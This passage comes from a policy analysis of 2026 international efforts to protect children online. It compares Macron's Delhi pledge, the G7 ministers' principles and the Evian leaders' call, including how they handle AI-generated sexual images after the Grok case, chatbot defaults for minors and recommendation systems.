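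Macron seems to have wanted to keep child protection out of the quarrel over regulation. He ended the passage by saying that protecting children was "not regulation" but "civilization". The line is good rhetoric but inaccurate, since a law that bans 14-year-olds from social networks is plainly regulation. It may still have been sensible diplomacy. *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), an account of the summit by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, complains that regulation had become "a faux pas" there and that critics were using the AI Act as a "cautionary tale". Not all the companies agreed with Krishnan, however. Altman told the summit that the world urgently needed "regulation or safeguards".

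### What Guterres and Modi said

Guterres spoke just before Macron, who referred to his remarks when announcing the pledge. The secretary-general devoted one sentence specifically to children: "No child should be a test subject for unregulated AI." The rest of *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* concerns wider questions, including a proposed $3 billion fund to help developing countries use AI. He also said that the future of AI could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires".

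The sentence about children differs in emphasis from Macron's pledge. His ban would keep children away from a service, but if children should not be test subjects, the company has to find out whether its product is safe before they use it.

Guterres developed the idea when the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance met in Geneva in July. In Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system that a child can reach:

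- No company should release such a system without safety testing specific to children and independent oversight.
- Companies must not let their AI make sexual images of children, and they must find, report and take down any that appear.
- If a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

This pledge would not be binding either, but an outsider could check whether a company was following it, which is impossible with Macron's sentence in Delhi. The second rule would also have applied directly to Grok.

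Modi, who spoke after Macron, did not take up his invitation to "join this club". According to the official English text on PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's website, he said AI must be "child-safe and family-guided", just as schools choose carefully what to teach. He did not mention an age limit or a ban. His most specific proposal concerned deepfakes. He wanted digital content labelled as authentic or made with AI, much as food carries nutrition labels, and called for watermarks and clear standards on sources.

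Labels would help people who might otherwise mistake a fake video for a real one, but they would do little for a child depicted in a sexual deepfake, because classmates may know the picture is fake and share it anyway.

Two days before Macron's speech, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government was discussing possible age limits with social media companies, according to China Daily. But Macron's "great news that India will join" went further than anything Modi said in his speech. The joint statement from Macron's visit (PMIndia, 2026) does not support Macron's claim either. In it, France invites India to help prepare the G7 summit, mainly on economic imbalances and international partnerships, but the statement does not mention protecting children online.

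The two governments made a more definite agreement in June, shortly before the Evian summit. Their India-France Innovation Roadmap 2030 (PMIndia, 2026) made online child safety a priority of their AI partnership. They planned to work on age assurance that protects users' privacy, safety by design, and safety standards for AI systems that deal with children. The roadmap contains no social media ban, but it addresses AI much more directly than the measure Macron had asked India to support in February.

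## What did the G7 ministers agree in May?

G7 ministers addressed children's online safety at two meetings in May 2026. The education ministers met on 19 May, and France published its own account of what they agreed. The digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and jointly adopted the Common Set of Principles. Companies that followed its seven principles would have to change a good deal, especially how they recommend posts and videos to teenagers. But the ministers set no minimum age for social media, no deadlines and no penalties, and they repeatedly tied the principles to existing laws.

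### The education ministers' meeting

According to the communiqué that the French G7 presidency drafted before the meeting, the ministers recognised that unsuitable content, online harassment and some patterns of use can harm children's attention, well-being and mental health. They committed schools to monitoring how pupils use digital technology during school time and teaching them to navigate the internet safely and critically. Schools should also support families and offer children alternatives to screens, such as sport and the arts.

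The presidency added that education systems "cannot bear this responsibility alone" and called for a "whole-of-society approach", but it did not say what anyone else should do and asked nothing of technology companies. The communiqué does not mention AI or sexual images, although a school has to respond when one pupil makes a fake nude of another. Macron's pledge against "AI and digital abuse" had little visible effect on this meeting, which kept to bullying, screen time and digital skills.

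### Age assurance without a minimum age

The digital ministers' first principle is that "effective age assurance is key" to a safer experience for minors. Services should use it to adapt what they offer to a child's age and to keep minors away from products that are illegal for them, such as pornography, alcohol and tobacco. A pornography site that admits anyone who clicks "I am over 18" would need a check that is harder for a 12-year-old to pass. A social network would need to know which accounts belong to minors so that it could give them safer settings.

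France had wanted to rule out self-declaration of age. The French Economy Ministry's press kit for the meeting listed age checks "excluant l'auto-déclaration" (excluding self-declaration) as part of the principles. The same press kit shows why, reporting that 67 percent of children aged 8 to 10 say they have a social media account, although most services' terms require users to be at least 13.

The text that the ministers adopted does not include the exclusion. They asked for "robust" and "reliable" methods, and asking users for a date of birth is neither. But they also wanted methods to be "risk-based" and to use "the least invasive means", so a company could argue that its service is low-risk and that asking for a date of birth is the least invasive check available.

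The ministers also wanted age assurance for other services that pose risks to minors, "consistent with applicable laws". This could mean that companies should check ages only where a law requires it, or that they may check ages as long as they break no law on privacy or free speech. Neither reading creates a new duty. In the French translation that the G7 (2026) presidency issued on 17 June, "applicable laws" becomes "lois nationales en vigueur" (national laws in force), which, taken literally, would leave out EU laws such as the DSA, though the translators probably did not intend that. They also called age checks "indispensable", which is stronger than the English word "key".

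The seven principles do not set a minimum age for social media. A social network could follow all of them and still let a 12-year-old have an account, provided the company adapted the account to her age. The French ministry's published aims for the meeting did not include an age limit either, although Macron was planning a ban for under-15s in France.

Britain was also considering restrictions, and had closed a consultation a few days earlier on measures that included possible bans or curfews for under-16s, according to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. The G7 ministers noted that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to the principles, so France and Britain could ban younger children from social media without the United States having to do the same.

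### Default settings and recommendations

The second principle is safety by design. A company would have to make minors' accounts private and safe by default, prevent strangers from contacting them or seeing their location without consent, and protect them from features that lead to compulsive use. It would also give parents tools to manage these settings and limit screen time.

The ministers did not say whether a minor may change the default settings without a parent. If a 14-year-old can easily make her account public, the default mainly protects children who never look at their settings.

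The same principle covers recommendation systems, the software that selects which posts or videos a user sees next. Many of these systems predict what will hold a person's attention and show that first, because longer visits let the company sell more advertising. The ministers wrote that, for minors, such systems "should not maximize" attention and engagement, but should favour content suited to the user's age and give minors and parents more control.

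This sentence would probably cost a company that depends on advertising more than any other in the document. The company would have to rank videos for teenagers by a different standard and accept that some of them will spend less time on the app. The ministers did not limit the sentence by referring to existing laws, but they gave no test for when a system "maximizes" engagement. A company could give slightly less weight to viewing time and say it had complied, and outsiders could hardly check this without access to its data.

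### Sexual images of children

The third principle is the closest to the Grok scandal. The ministers declared that the creation and distribution of child sexual abuse material "must be prevented", along with "criminal activity related to non-consensual intimate imagery". They used "must" nowhere else in the seven principles. They expressly included both kinds of material when made with AI.

To comply, the maker of an image generator would have to ensure that it will not undress a child in a photograph, and would have to test this before release. A social network would have to find and remove such images and stop users from posting them again. But the ministers spelled out none of these steps. They set no time limit for removing an image and did not mention image generators or their makers. Their only specific request to industry was that companies "at a minimum endorse" the Voluntary Principles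 of 2020, written before AI image generators were widely available.

Two qualifications limit the principle further. Prevention must be "consistent with G7 members' current applicable legal obligations", so the ministers did not promise to close any gap in their laws. For intimate images of people of any age, the principle covers only "criminal activity". This matters in a case like Grok's, where many of the images showed people in swimwear or underwear. Such a picture can humiliate someone without being a crime in every country.

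Under the rest of the principle, governments should ensure that victims have help and support and that the police have what they need to investigate. In their main declaration, adopted the same day, the G7 (2026) ministers added that intimate images and sexualised content may affect girls and young women disproportionately. This fits what researchers found about Grok, but it is not in the principles.

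### Parental controls and education

Under the fourth principle, parents should have controls that are effective, easy to use and respectful of privacy. They should also be interoperable, meaning that products from different companies can work together. A father who set a nine o'clock limit on his daughter's phone could then have it apply to her games console and video app too, without setting it again on each.

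Interoperability would require companies to agree on common technical signals and let a competitor's software control part of their own product, which they have commercial reasons to avoid. The ministers asked for it only "when technically feasible" and did not say who decides what is feasible. In practice the company would often decide, since it knows its own systems best.

The fifth principle is about teaching children to understand digital technology and to recognise risks. Schools would do much of this work, but companies have a share in it:

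- They should write terms and conditions that a child can understand.
- They should show how they use personal data to decide what a user sees, and offer clear ways to change this.
- They should display prominently where minors and parents can report harm or illegal content.

The ministers also wanted users to be able to identify AI-made content and its origin "through technical means", which could be a visible label or a hidden watermark. They did not choose a method or a common standard. Most of these changes would take little work compared with building a new recommendation system, and a large company could probably make them within months.

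### Risk assessment and data for researchers

Under the sixth principle, companies should assess and reduce risks to minors. Before adding a tool that edits photographs, for example, a company would consider how people might use it to harm children, and then add safeguards or drop the tool. Vergnolle found that X's published risk reports contained no such assessment for Grok. The ministers also gave examples of protection, including rapid alerts about criminal activity, clearly marked sources of help, and ways for minors to report problems.

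The ministers' wording is mild. Services should "maintain responsive efforts" to assess risks, which implies that they already make such efforts, and again only in line with "current applicable legal obligations". Companies should "promote meaningful transparency" about their safeguards, but the ministers did not ask them to publish their assessments, submit to an independent audit or hold back a product that fails. A company could write a careful assessment, keep it private and still claim to have followed the principle.

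The seventh principle calls on companies to cooperate with governments, parents, teachers, doctors, researchers and others. A company that took it seriously would give researchers enough data to study, for instance, how often its system shows videos about self-harm to 13-year-olds. X had instead blocked AlgorithmWatch.

The ministers wrote only that sharing data "can improve understanding" of the risks, which does not commit anyone to sharing it. The UK government went further in its summary, saying the countries had agreed that data sharing between platforms, parents and researchers "should be improved".

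The governments themselves promised to cooperate more closely, listen to minors and parents when making policy, and define common priorities for research. Since February, France had been considering a scientific platform on the risks to minors, but in May the G7 ministers recorded only that the French presidency would "initiate discussions on building a scientific initiative".

### The talks with the United States

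Two days before the meeting, after three months of negotiations, French officials said the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*). They said it also refused to commit to tackling the technology sector's environmental impact, which they called the hardest subject to agree on. This is the French account of the talks, and the finished texts fit it well.

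Despite its hostility to regulation, the United States agreed to age assurance, protective default settings and the sentence against maximising minors' attention. The French press kit listed Michael Kratsios as the American participant. Three months earlier, he had told the Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could support the principles without contradicting himself because they create no international authority and do not bind American companies.

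Two features of the text probably made it easier for the United States to agree. The ministers called freedom of expression and privacy "a core part of protecting minors online", which addresses the American complaint that Europe restricts speech. They also gave parents a large role, mentioning them in every principle except the one on sexual images, so a government that dislikes regulating companies can read much of the document as a plan to help families.

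France got much less on energy, where it had wanted the G7 to look at water, metals, electronic waste and pollution as well as electricity. The ministers acknowledged that digital technology uses more and more natural resources and that AI will put growing pressure on power grids. But their main remedies were more energy supply, better grids and the voluntary sharing of good practice. They only "note" a French overview of ways to make the sector more efficient.

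The published texts show traces of negotiation. The declaration's passage on energy contains two stray closing brackets, and negotiators normally use square brackets to mark words they have not yet agreed on. In the University of Toronto's copy of the G7 ministers' principles, the sixth begins "Minors' safety is ensured safeguarded by", apparently because someone replaced "ensured" with the weaker "safeguarded" and forgot to delete the original word.

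The French news agency AFP reported progress and common ground on child protection in an article CP24 published as *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. Although "limited" in the headline applies to both subjects, AFP explained it mainly by the weak result on energy.

France's minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, conceded that hoping for "very precise, robust actions" from the United States on the environment was asking a lot. But she was pleased that the Americans had recognised the need to discuss it, which they had not done when the talks began. She called this "a huge step", according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*.

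### How well the claims about the principles hold up

Le Hénanff made much stronger claims about children. She said the declaration would allow governments "to be far more demanding" towards platforms and "leave them no choice but to change their way of working". The ministers' text does not support the second claim, because they "call on" companies to put the principles into action, and a company can decline. The French officials said one of the seven governments would not even discuss regulating the industry.

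She made a more defensible point at the same press conference. Jiji Press' *G7 Adopts Common Principles to Protect Minors over Internet Use* reports that Le Hénanff said the principles would serve as a basis for stricter requirements for platforms. A parliament that wants to regulate recommendation systems can now point out that all seven governments, including the American one, have said these systems should not maximise children's attention. That may help it argue with a company or with Washington, though it would still have to pass the law.

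The European Commission said the principles were inspired by EU rules, which is largely right about their content. According to the French press kit, France based its proposal on the DSA, the EU's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under that law, and a 2024 French law. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to assess risks, for example. But the EU can also fine platforms that fail in their duties, as it did X in 2025, and the G7 ministers did not adopt that kind of enforcement.

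In 2021, under a British presidency, the G7 adopted internet safety principles and an action plan against child sexual abuse. The British government therefore exaggerated when it called the May 2026 agreement the "first-ever" joint approach to protecting children online. The 2026 text is broader, particularly on AI-made images and design that encourages compulsive use.

Two other claims by the British government go beyond the ministers' text. It said the principles centred partly on "addressing risks to children from AI chatbots", but the ministers mentioned chatbots only in their introduction, as an example of a technology that can make existing risks worse. The seven principles never use the word, though they presumably cover chatbots as "digital services". The government also reported a commitment to closer cooperation between companies and children. The ministers listed parents, teachers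 and experts on child development among the people companies should consult, but not children. The ministers promised to listen to minors themselves, but only when making public policy.

World Vision, an international children's charity, noticed this weakness. In *G7 Principles Mark Step Forward for Children's Safety Online* (Harvey, 2026), it asked governments and companies for stronger commitments to involve children in designing and governing digital services. It welcomed the principles as "an important step" but said "the real test will be implementation", meaning clear and enforceable action.

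To support its case, the charity cited a 26,385 percent rise in AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in one year. That is about 265 times as many videos as the year before, which suggests that the earlier number was very small. The figure is good evidence that the problem was growing fast, but we can't tell from it how many videos there were.

The French association e-Enfance had more direct contact with the talks. It had followed them for months and attended a meeting that Le Hénanff organised the day before the ministers met. It runs 3018, a French service for reporting online abuse, which in 2025 received 124,500 reports of cyberbullying, threats and intimate images shared without consent. e-Enfance said the principles reinforced what it had argued for more than twenty years, but it promised to work to turn them into "effective obligations", which it did not think they were yet.

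UNICEF also wanted companies to face obligations soon. "We were too slow with social media," said its deputy executive director, Kitty van der Heijden, in UNICEF's *First-ever G7 principles to protect children online* (2026). The agency asked the G7 to publish and deliver "the agreed implementation plan", with clear timelines and accountability. France had intended since February to add an action plan to the principles, so officials may well have agreed on one. But the ministers mentioned no such plan in the principles or their declaration, and the only future date in either is 2027, when the United States takes over the G7 presidency.

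## What did the G7 leaders agree at Evian in June?

On 17 June, the last day of the Evian summit, the leaders of all seven G7 countries, including the United States, called on technology companies to make their services safer for minors. They were firmer than their ministers about sexual images of children and said more about chatbots. But they dropped the ministers' statement that recommendation systems should not maximise minors' attention, and set no minimum age for social media. Like the ministers, they did not name Grok, X or xAI. The only deadline they set was for the ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026.

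Five guest countries, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, also supported the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026). The leaders said the call came from discussion among the seven members, after "productive exchanges of views" with the guests, so the guests probably endorsed the text without negotiating it line by line. The call contains no social media ban, so supporting it did not make India part of Macron's "club" of countries planning such bans.

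### How the leaders changed the ministers' text

The call is evidently based on the Common Set of Principles. It repeats whole phrases, including the slip "ensured safeguarded" from the sixth principle. Where the wording differs, the change was probably deliberate.

| Subject | Ministers, 29 May | Leaders, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a minor | "Children and adolescents" | "Children and youth under 18" |
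| Age assurance | "Robust" and "reliable", with pornography, alcohol and tobacco as examples | "Effective and innovative", with no examples |
| Recommendation systems | Favour suitable content and do "not maximize" attention | Favour suitable content |
| Chatbots | In the introduction only | Safety settings by default |
| AI-made content | Ensure that users can identify it | Support the industry's "ongoing efforts" |
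| Sexual images of children | "Must be prevented" | Companies "must" detect and remove them |
| Violent extremism | Not mentioned | A separate request |
| Freedom of expression | "A core part of protecting minors online" | Not mentioned |
| Listening to minors | Promised when making policy | Not mentioned |
| Date for a review | None | End of 2026 |

The agreement doesn't mention freedom of expression, which is surprising because the American government had complained so much about European limits on speech. Perhaps its negotiators no longer needed the reference. The leaders tied age assurance to "respective jurisdictions, national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which leaves American law on free speech unchanged.

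### Age assurance and parental controls

The leaders first ask companies to develop and use systems that give minors "safe, secure and age-appropriate experiences". Age assurance is one way to do this, and companies should protect users' privacy when they check ages.

The change from "robust" and "reliable" to "effective and innovative" probably matters little, because asking users to enter their date of birth is not effective either. The loss of the examples matters more. The ministers had said that age assurance should keep minors away from products that are illegal for them, which clearly covered pornography sites. The leaders asked all digital services for age-appropriate experiences and did not say which services most need to check ages.

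They also wanted parents to have controls that are "meaningful and easy-to-use", but dropped the ministers' request that controls from different companies work together.

On the eve of the leaders' session, AFP's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026) reported that Canada and Britain were banning social media for under-16s and that France was likely to follow. Three of the seven governments therefore favoured an age limit, but the leaders' call doesn't contain one. The leaders promised only to work for a safe experience "through all relevant tools", a phrase broad enough to cover a ban in Canada and parental controls in the United States.

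### Chatbots and AI companions

The second request goes well beyond the ministers' text. The leaders recognised that conversational AI, their term for chatbots and AI companions, can undermine children's well-being and safety. They said it was important for providers to build in protective default settings for minors, including parental controls and age assurance, "in a timely manner".

In practice, a 14-year-old who opened a companion app would get the safer version by default. The app might refuse sexual role-play, and might direct her to a helpline if she wrote about killing herself. The leaders did not give these examples themselves, and they did not say which settings they had in mind or exactly how chatbots harm children. Their request is also weakly worded ("It is important for providers to"), and "timely" could mean next month or in two years.

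Safer defaults for minors are also hard to apply in practice, because a provider has to know which users are minors and every method of age assurance is sometimes wrong. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*, published shortly before the summit, recommends that providers apply the protective settings when they can't determine a user's age. Some adults would then get a more restricted chatbot until they proved their age. The leaders did not say whether they would rather companies mistakenly restricted adults or mistakenly gave minors the adult settings.

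They had good reason to single out chatbots. *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026), an announcement by the Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that brings together governments, companies and charities, says that nearly two in three young Europeans already use generative AI, but the underlying Eurostat figure of 63.8 percent covers people aged 16 to 24, most of whom are adults. The announcement also gives more relevant figures for the UK, where 66.5 percent of 13- to 18-year-olds were using generative AI in 2025 and the share using it weekly had risen from 31.1 to 45.6 percent in a year. In the United States, 13.1 percent of people aged 12 to 21 used it for advice on their mental health.

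### Marking AI-made content

The leaders said it was important for children to be able to tell real from synthetic content and find out where it came from, but they asked for very little. They supported the "ongoing efforts by the industry" to make its technical methods more reliable, and encouraged governments and companies to keep talking while "approaches to content transparency continue to be explored".

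G7 ministers had wanted to ensure that users, especially minors, could identify synthetic content. The leaders instead supported the work companies were already doing on this. A company that labels AI-made pictures with a mark anyone can crop out could fairly say it was still exploring better approaches.

There is a reasonable case for this caution, since labelling methods were still changing and a government that chose one too early might have locked in a poor one. But the leaders could have set a goal without choosing a method, for example by asking that a label survive a screenshot or a repost on another platform.

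### Detecting and removing sexual images

The leaders used their strongest language on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The ministers had written that such material "must be prevented", without saying by whom. The leaders wrote that digital service providers "must implement effective detection and removal measures on their platforms", the only time they used "must" in the call.

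X would have fallen short of this in January, when people could still open some of Grok's images after X had removed the posts. "Effective" removal would presumably have to include the image file as well as the post.

The leaders made two other changes that fit the Grok case:

- They committed themselves to prohibiting the "manipulation" of such images as well as their generation and distribution. X users had mostly asked Grok to alter photographs of real people.
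- They called the prohibition "a non-negotiable principle in the development and deployment" of AI systems. This applies to the company that builds an image generator, whereas detection and removal begin only after somebody has made an image.

If the principle is non-negotiable, a company should not release an image tool that will undress children and then fix it after complaints. But the leaders did not say how companies should prevent this, for example by testing tools before release or blocking certain requests with a filter. They also set no time limit for removing an image and did not say whether companies should search private messages.

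The leaders kept the ministers' two main qualifications. The commitment applies "in accordance with national circumstances and legal frameworks", and for intimate images it covers only "criminal activity", which could still exclude many of Grok's swimwear pictures. Although the sentence uses the word "must", it is no more legally binding than the rest of the call.

The leaders extended the passage to grooming and to sexual extortion, in which an offender threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or sends more. They acknowledged that boys and young men are victims of these crimes too, although girls may be affected more. But they left out support for victims and resources for the police, which the ministers had included.

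### Recruitment by extremists and criminals

The fifth request was mostly new. The ministers had listed recruitment by organised criminal groups among the risks to minors but had not given it its own principle, and they had not mentioned extremism or terrorism.

The leaders committed to countering children's exposure to both. They said companies should adopt "appropriate safeguards" and work with the police to reduce the recruitment of minors, especially into drug trafficking and violent extremism. For example, a gang might use a messaging app to offer a 15-year-old money to carry a package across town. A platform could look for such offers, remove them and tell the police who posted them.

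Governments with very different views on regulation can easily support this, since every interior ministry already fights terrorism and drug gangs. But it has little to do with AI, and the leaders did not explain what counts as an appropriate safeguard.

### The missing sentence on attention

The leaders' call leaves out the ministers' statement that recommendation systems "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online". It keeps the sentence before it, which says that these systems should favour content suited to a child's age, and the idea after it, that parents and minors should have tools to control what they see.

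The leaders noted in their introduction that features designed to maximise attention can lead to "compulsive and habit-forming behaviours" and "have raised concerns", but they did not ask companies to do anything about those features.

A day before the call, Warren (2026) explained in *Gen Z and Gen AI*, an analysis for the G7 Research Group, that the ministers' sentence was important because the parts of the brain that respond to attention and approval from others are highly sensitive in adolescence, while those responsible for self-control are still developing. Warren therefore read the sentence as an implicit admission that individual users can do only so much against a product designed to keep them watching.

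If that is right, the leaders kept the weaker remedy. A time limit that a teenager can switch off depends on self-control she has not yet fully developed. One set by her parents works only if they know about it and keep enforcing it. A company could protect her by changing how it ranks videos, whether or not anyone in the family changed the settings.

On 1 June UNICEF also welcomed the principles' commitment to recommendation systems that put children's safety and well-being above engagement. In July, after the Evian summit, the 5Rights Foundation (2026), which campaigns for children's rights online, published a joint statement warning that AI systems designed to maximise engagement "can exploit children's developmental vulnerabilities".

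None of the governments seems to have explained the change. The most likely reason is American resistance. French officials had said in May that the United States would not discuss regulating the industry, and this sentence threatened companies' advertising income most directly. But this is a guess, because the United States had accepted the same sentence nineteen days earlier.

The ministers' text still stands, and the leaders "welcome" it twice in their call. Campaigners can therefore still quote the sentence to a company as something seven governments agreed to, though the company can reply that the leaders of those governments did not repeat it in their call.

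### What campaigners had asked for

Two days before the call, 95 young people from 19 countries published a manifesto on AI through iRAISE, the International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child. They released it at a Paris event that carried the official label of France's G7 presidency. They asked world leaders to "protect our education, mental health and social well-being" as chatbots, companions and AI agents spread. They wrote that the safeguards "cannot be left solely to the companies developing these tools", or to adults who had not grown up with AI.

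iRAISE is not purely a campaign group. The Paris Peace Forum's *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among its participants, alongside nine governments, including France's, and charities such as 5Rights and e-Enfance. The manifesto's line about companies is more notable for that, since some of the companies in question belong to the coalition that published it.

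The leaders partly met the manifesto's first demand by making a separate request about chatbots. They did much less about the second. They left companies to design the safeguards and offered young people no part in the work, though their ministers had at least promised to listen to minors. The leaders' list of those who should study AI's effects on children included researchers, education systems and digital service providers, but not young people.

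The coalition also presented a scientific report that day on how generative AI affects children from birth to 17. Mathilde Cerioli and Daniel Hipp, the researchers who led it, asked G7 countries to adopt different policies for different stages of development. A chatbot that helps a 16-year-old with chemistry may be a poor companion for a six-year-old who partly believes it is alive. The leaders used the phrase "age-appropriate" several times but treated everyone under 18 as one group.

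Clara Chappaz, France's AI ambassador, wanted companies to evaluate their models "before they come into the hands of children". The leaders supported "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing how AI models affect minors' safety, but they presented these as a way to improve research, not as a condition for releasing a product.

Campaigners were still asking for such a condition in July. The 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* argued that mandatory tests would not be a new obligation, because governments had already accepted the underlying duties in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

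Before the summit, Leanda Barrington-Leach, the director of 5Rights, told AFP that child protection was the only area in which the United States could be persuaded to sign something saying "there needs to be oversight and rules". She also thought companies would not openly resist, "because it looks very bad for them".

She was right that the United States would sign. AFP's *G7 insta a las empresas tecnológicas a reforzar la protección* (2026) specifically reported that it had joined the call. But what it signed provides little oversight. The leaders wrote that "transparency and accountability are essential" without saying who would hold companies to account or how.

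### What OpenAI had asked for

OpenAI's proposals before the summit were in several ways more demanding than the text the leaders adopted. It set out nine principles, and said that any agreement the G7 reached should be based on them. Among other things, OpenAI wanted:

- Companies to assess the risks to young people every year and act on what they find.
- A ban on privacy-invasive targeted advertising to minors and on selling their personal data.
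- Independent audits based on common standards, with laws that let governments check and enforce compliance.

It also called for an international institute on AI safety for young people, which could continue the work after the summit. The leaders promised to foster research, but did not set up an institute or mention advertising or audits.

OpenAI may have had selfish reasons for wanting rules. It said that its principles already shaped how it ran ChatGPT, so a law based on them might cost it less than it would cost its competitors. One set of standards would also be cheaper to follow than seven different laws. The company still opposed some restrictions. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said "You can't do literacy by banning books" at the company's own event in Paris that week, where he argued for teaching children to use AI.

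The comparison with books is weak because a book doesn't answer a lonely teenager at two in the morning or remember what she told it last week. Still, OpenAI's motives don't make its proposals bad. The leaders could have asked for audits and yearly risk assessments without going beyond what OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies, said it would accept.

### Lunch with the AI executives

The leaders met the heads of the main AI companies at a working lunch on the day they issued the call. The Associated Press report *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) gives the official theme as "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) also lists Alexandr Wang of Meta,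 Arthur Mensch of France's Mistral, Aidan Gomez of Canada's Cohere and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce.

Neither list includes Musk or anyone else from xAI, so the company whose chatbot had drawn the most news coverage to sexual deepfakes of children was apparently not represented.

Macron had said beforehand that the day's talks would cover how to "improve cyber security and protect our children and our democracies", according to CNA's *Macron winds up G7 with AI, Trump dinner* (2026). But access to American AI had become more urgent. The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security, and the company had to suspend access for all its customers. European governments came to Evian worried that Washington could cut them off from technology they relied on.

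The conversation seems to have been mostly about that. Diplomats called the talks on sharing the most advanced models "delicate and evolving", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Amodei and Hassabis proposed that the United States lead a coalition to shape international AI standards, and Altman proposed an international forum for testing AI. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that he also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The young people had written something similar in their manifesto two days earlier, though Altman was speaking about AI in general.

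The lunch was closed to the press, so it is hard to know what anyone said about children. La Nación's *El G7 llamó a los líderes de empresas de IA* (2026) reported that the leaders used the meeting to ask the executives for safe, protected and age-appropriate experiences. That wording is almost identical to the first request in the call, so the Argentine newspaper may have been describing the published text rather than a separate discussion over lunch.

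No company appears to have made a promise about children at the summit. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that the lunch produced no binding commitments on any subject. The leaders did not ask companies to sign their call, although the G7 had asked companies to endorse the Voluntary Principles of 2020. The Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter of commitments on safer AI for children, came almost five months later and was not a G7 text.

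### The year-end deadline

In the call, the G7 leaders asked their ministers to meet regularly and to review progress by the end of 2026. This is the only date in the call, and the ministers' principles include none. It meets a small part of UNICEF's request for an implementation plan with clear timelines.

The duty falls on the ministers, so companies have no deadline of their own. The leaders also didn't say how the ministers should measure progress. The ministers could count the companies that have introduced age assurance, check how quickly platforms remove abuse images, or just record that officials have held useful meetings. The leaders didn't ask them to publish the result.

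The date does have one advantage for France, because the assessment is due before it hands the presidency to the United States.

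## What did France do after the summit?

On 20 October, France chaired an online meeting of G7 digital ministers and proposed an international platform for research on the risks minors face online. On 10 November, it published a voluntary charter on AI and children, which OpenAI signed. The same day, a group of experts advised Macron to require companies to assess the risks of AI products before releasing them to the public. The charter is not a G7 text, and neither the charter nor the October meeting gave companies new legal duties.

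### The ministers' meeting in October

The meeting followed up on the ministers' session in May and the Evian summit. It covered the security of frontier AI (the most capable models) and the protection of minors online. The five guest countries from Evian joined only for the discussion on protecting minors. Japan's communications ministry published an account the next day, which 春夏冬 (2026) summarised for a Japanese news site in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*.

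France issued a chair's statement, but only on frontier AI. It described two kinds of risk: models behaving in ways their makers did not intend, which could lead to a loss of human control, and people misusing models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. France did not list sexual images of children among the kinds of misuse.

The ministers also discussed what developers could do to reduce these risks at every stage, including before release. Campaigners had wanted the G7 to require pre-release testing to protect children, but the leaders had not done so in June. A company that checks whether its model will help someone make a weapon could also check how the model answers a 14-year-old who writes about suicide.

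France could have published a chair's statement on minors too. It may have thought that a third text in five months was unnecessary, or that a statement in its own name would add little to what all seven governments had already signed.

Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting about his country's programmes to teach people of all ages, including children, to deal with false information and abuse online. He also promised to work closely with the other members to protect children's rights. Any G7 government could support such programmes, since they don't require technology companies to do anything.

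### The proposed scientific platform

France's main proposal on minors was an "international platform for scientific cooperation" on the risks young people face online. France had been considering something similar since February. In October, the Japanese ministry reported that talks about launching it were still to come.

The Japanese account gives no details of the platform's budget, members or powers. The name suggests it would bring together researchers from different countries, which could be useful because G7 governments were choosing very different policies. If Britain keeps under-16s off social media while Japan relies on education, researchers could ask teenagers in both countries the same questions about sleep, bullying and mood, before and after the British change. They would still have to rule out other causes, but they would learn more than from two national studies with different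 questionnaires.

Access to data is a harder problem. Surveys can show how teenagers feel, but only the companies know what their systems recommended to them. Unless governments give the platform's researchers a right to that data, the researchers will depend on what companies choose to share.

### The coalition behind the charter

France published the November charter through the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. France, Spain and Kenya had led the coalition's launch in Geneva in July, during the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance. France Diplomatie's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) counts 18 states and several UN agencies as participants, and describes the coalition as building on France's work in the G7. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, was a founding partner, according to its *Coalition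 launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Paris Peace Forum (2025) had announced another coalition on children and AI in February 2025, with the organisation everyone.ai. That coalition brought together governments, companies, teachers and researchers to write guidelines for AI systems that affect children.

Of the three countries that led the July launch, only France belongs to the G7. The coalition lets France continue without waiting for all seven members to agree, and it can keep working after the G7 presidency passes to the United States. It is closer to Macron's promise about "AI and digital abuse" than the "coalition of willings" he described in Delhi, which was mainly about keeping children off social networks. But it has no more power than the G7 to compel companies to act.

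### What the companies promised

The French presidency published the charter on 10 November, during the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Three of the five headings on the Élysée page concern research and the reporting of results. Two days later, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* confirmed that the company had signed and summarised the text. The commitments include the following:

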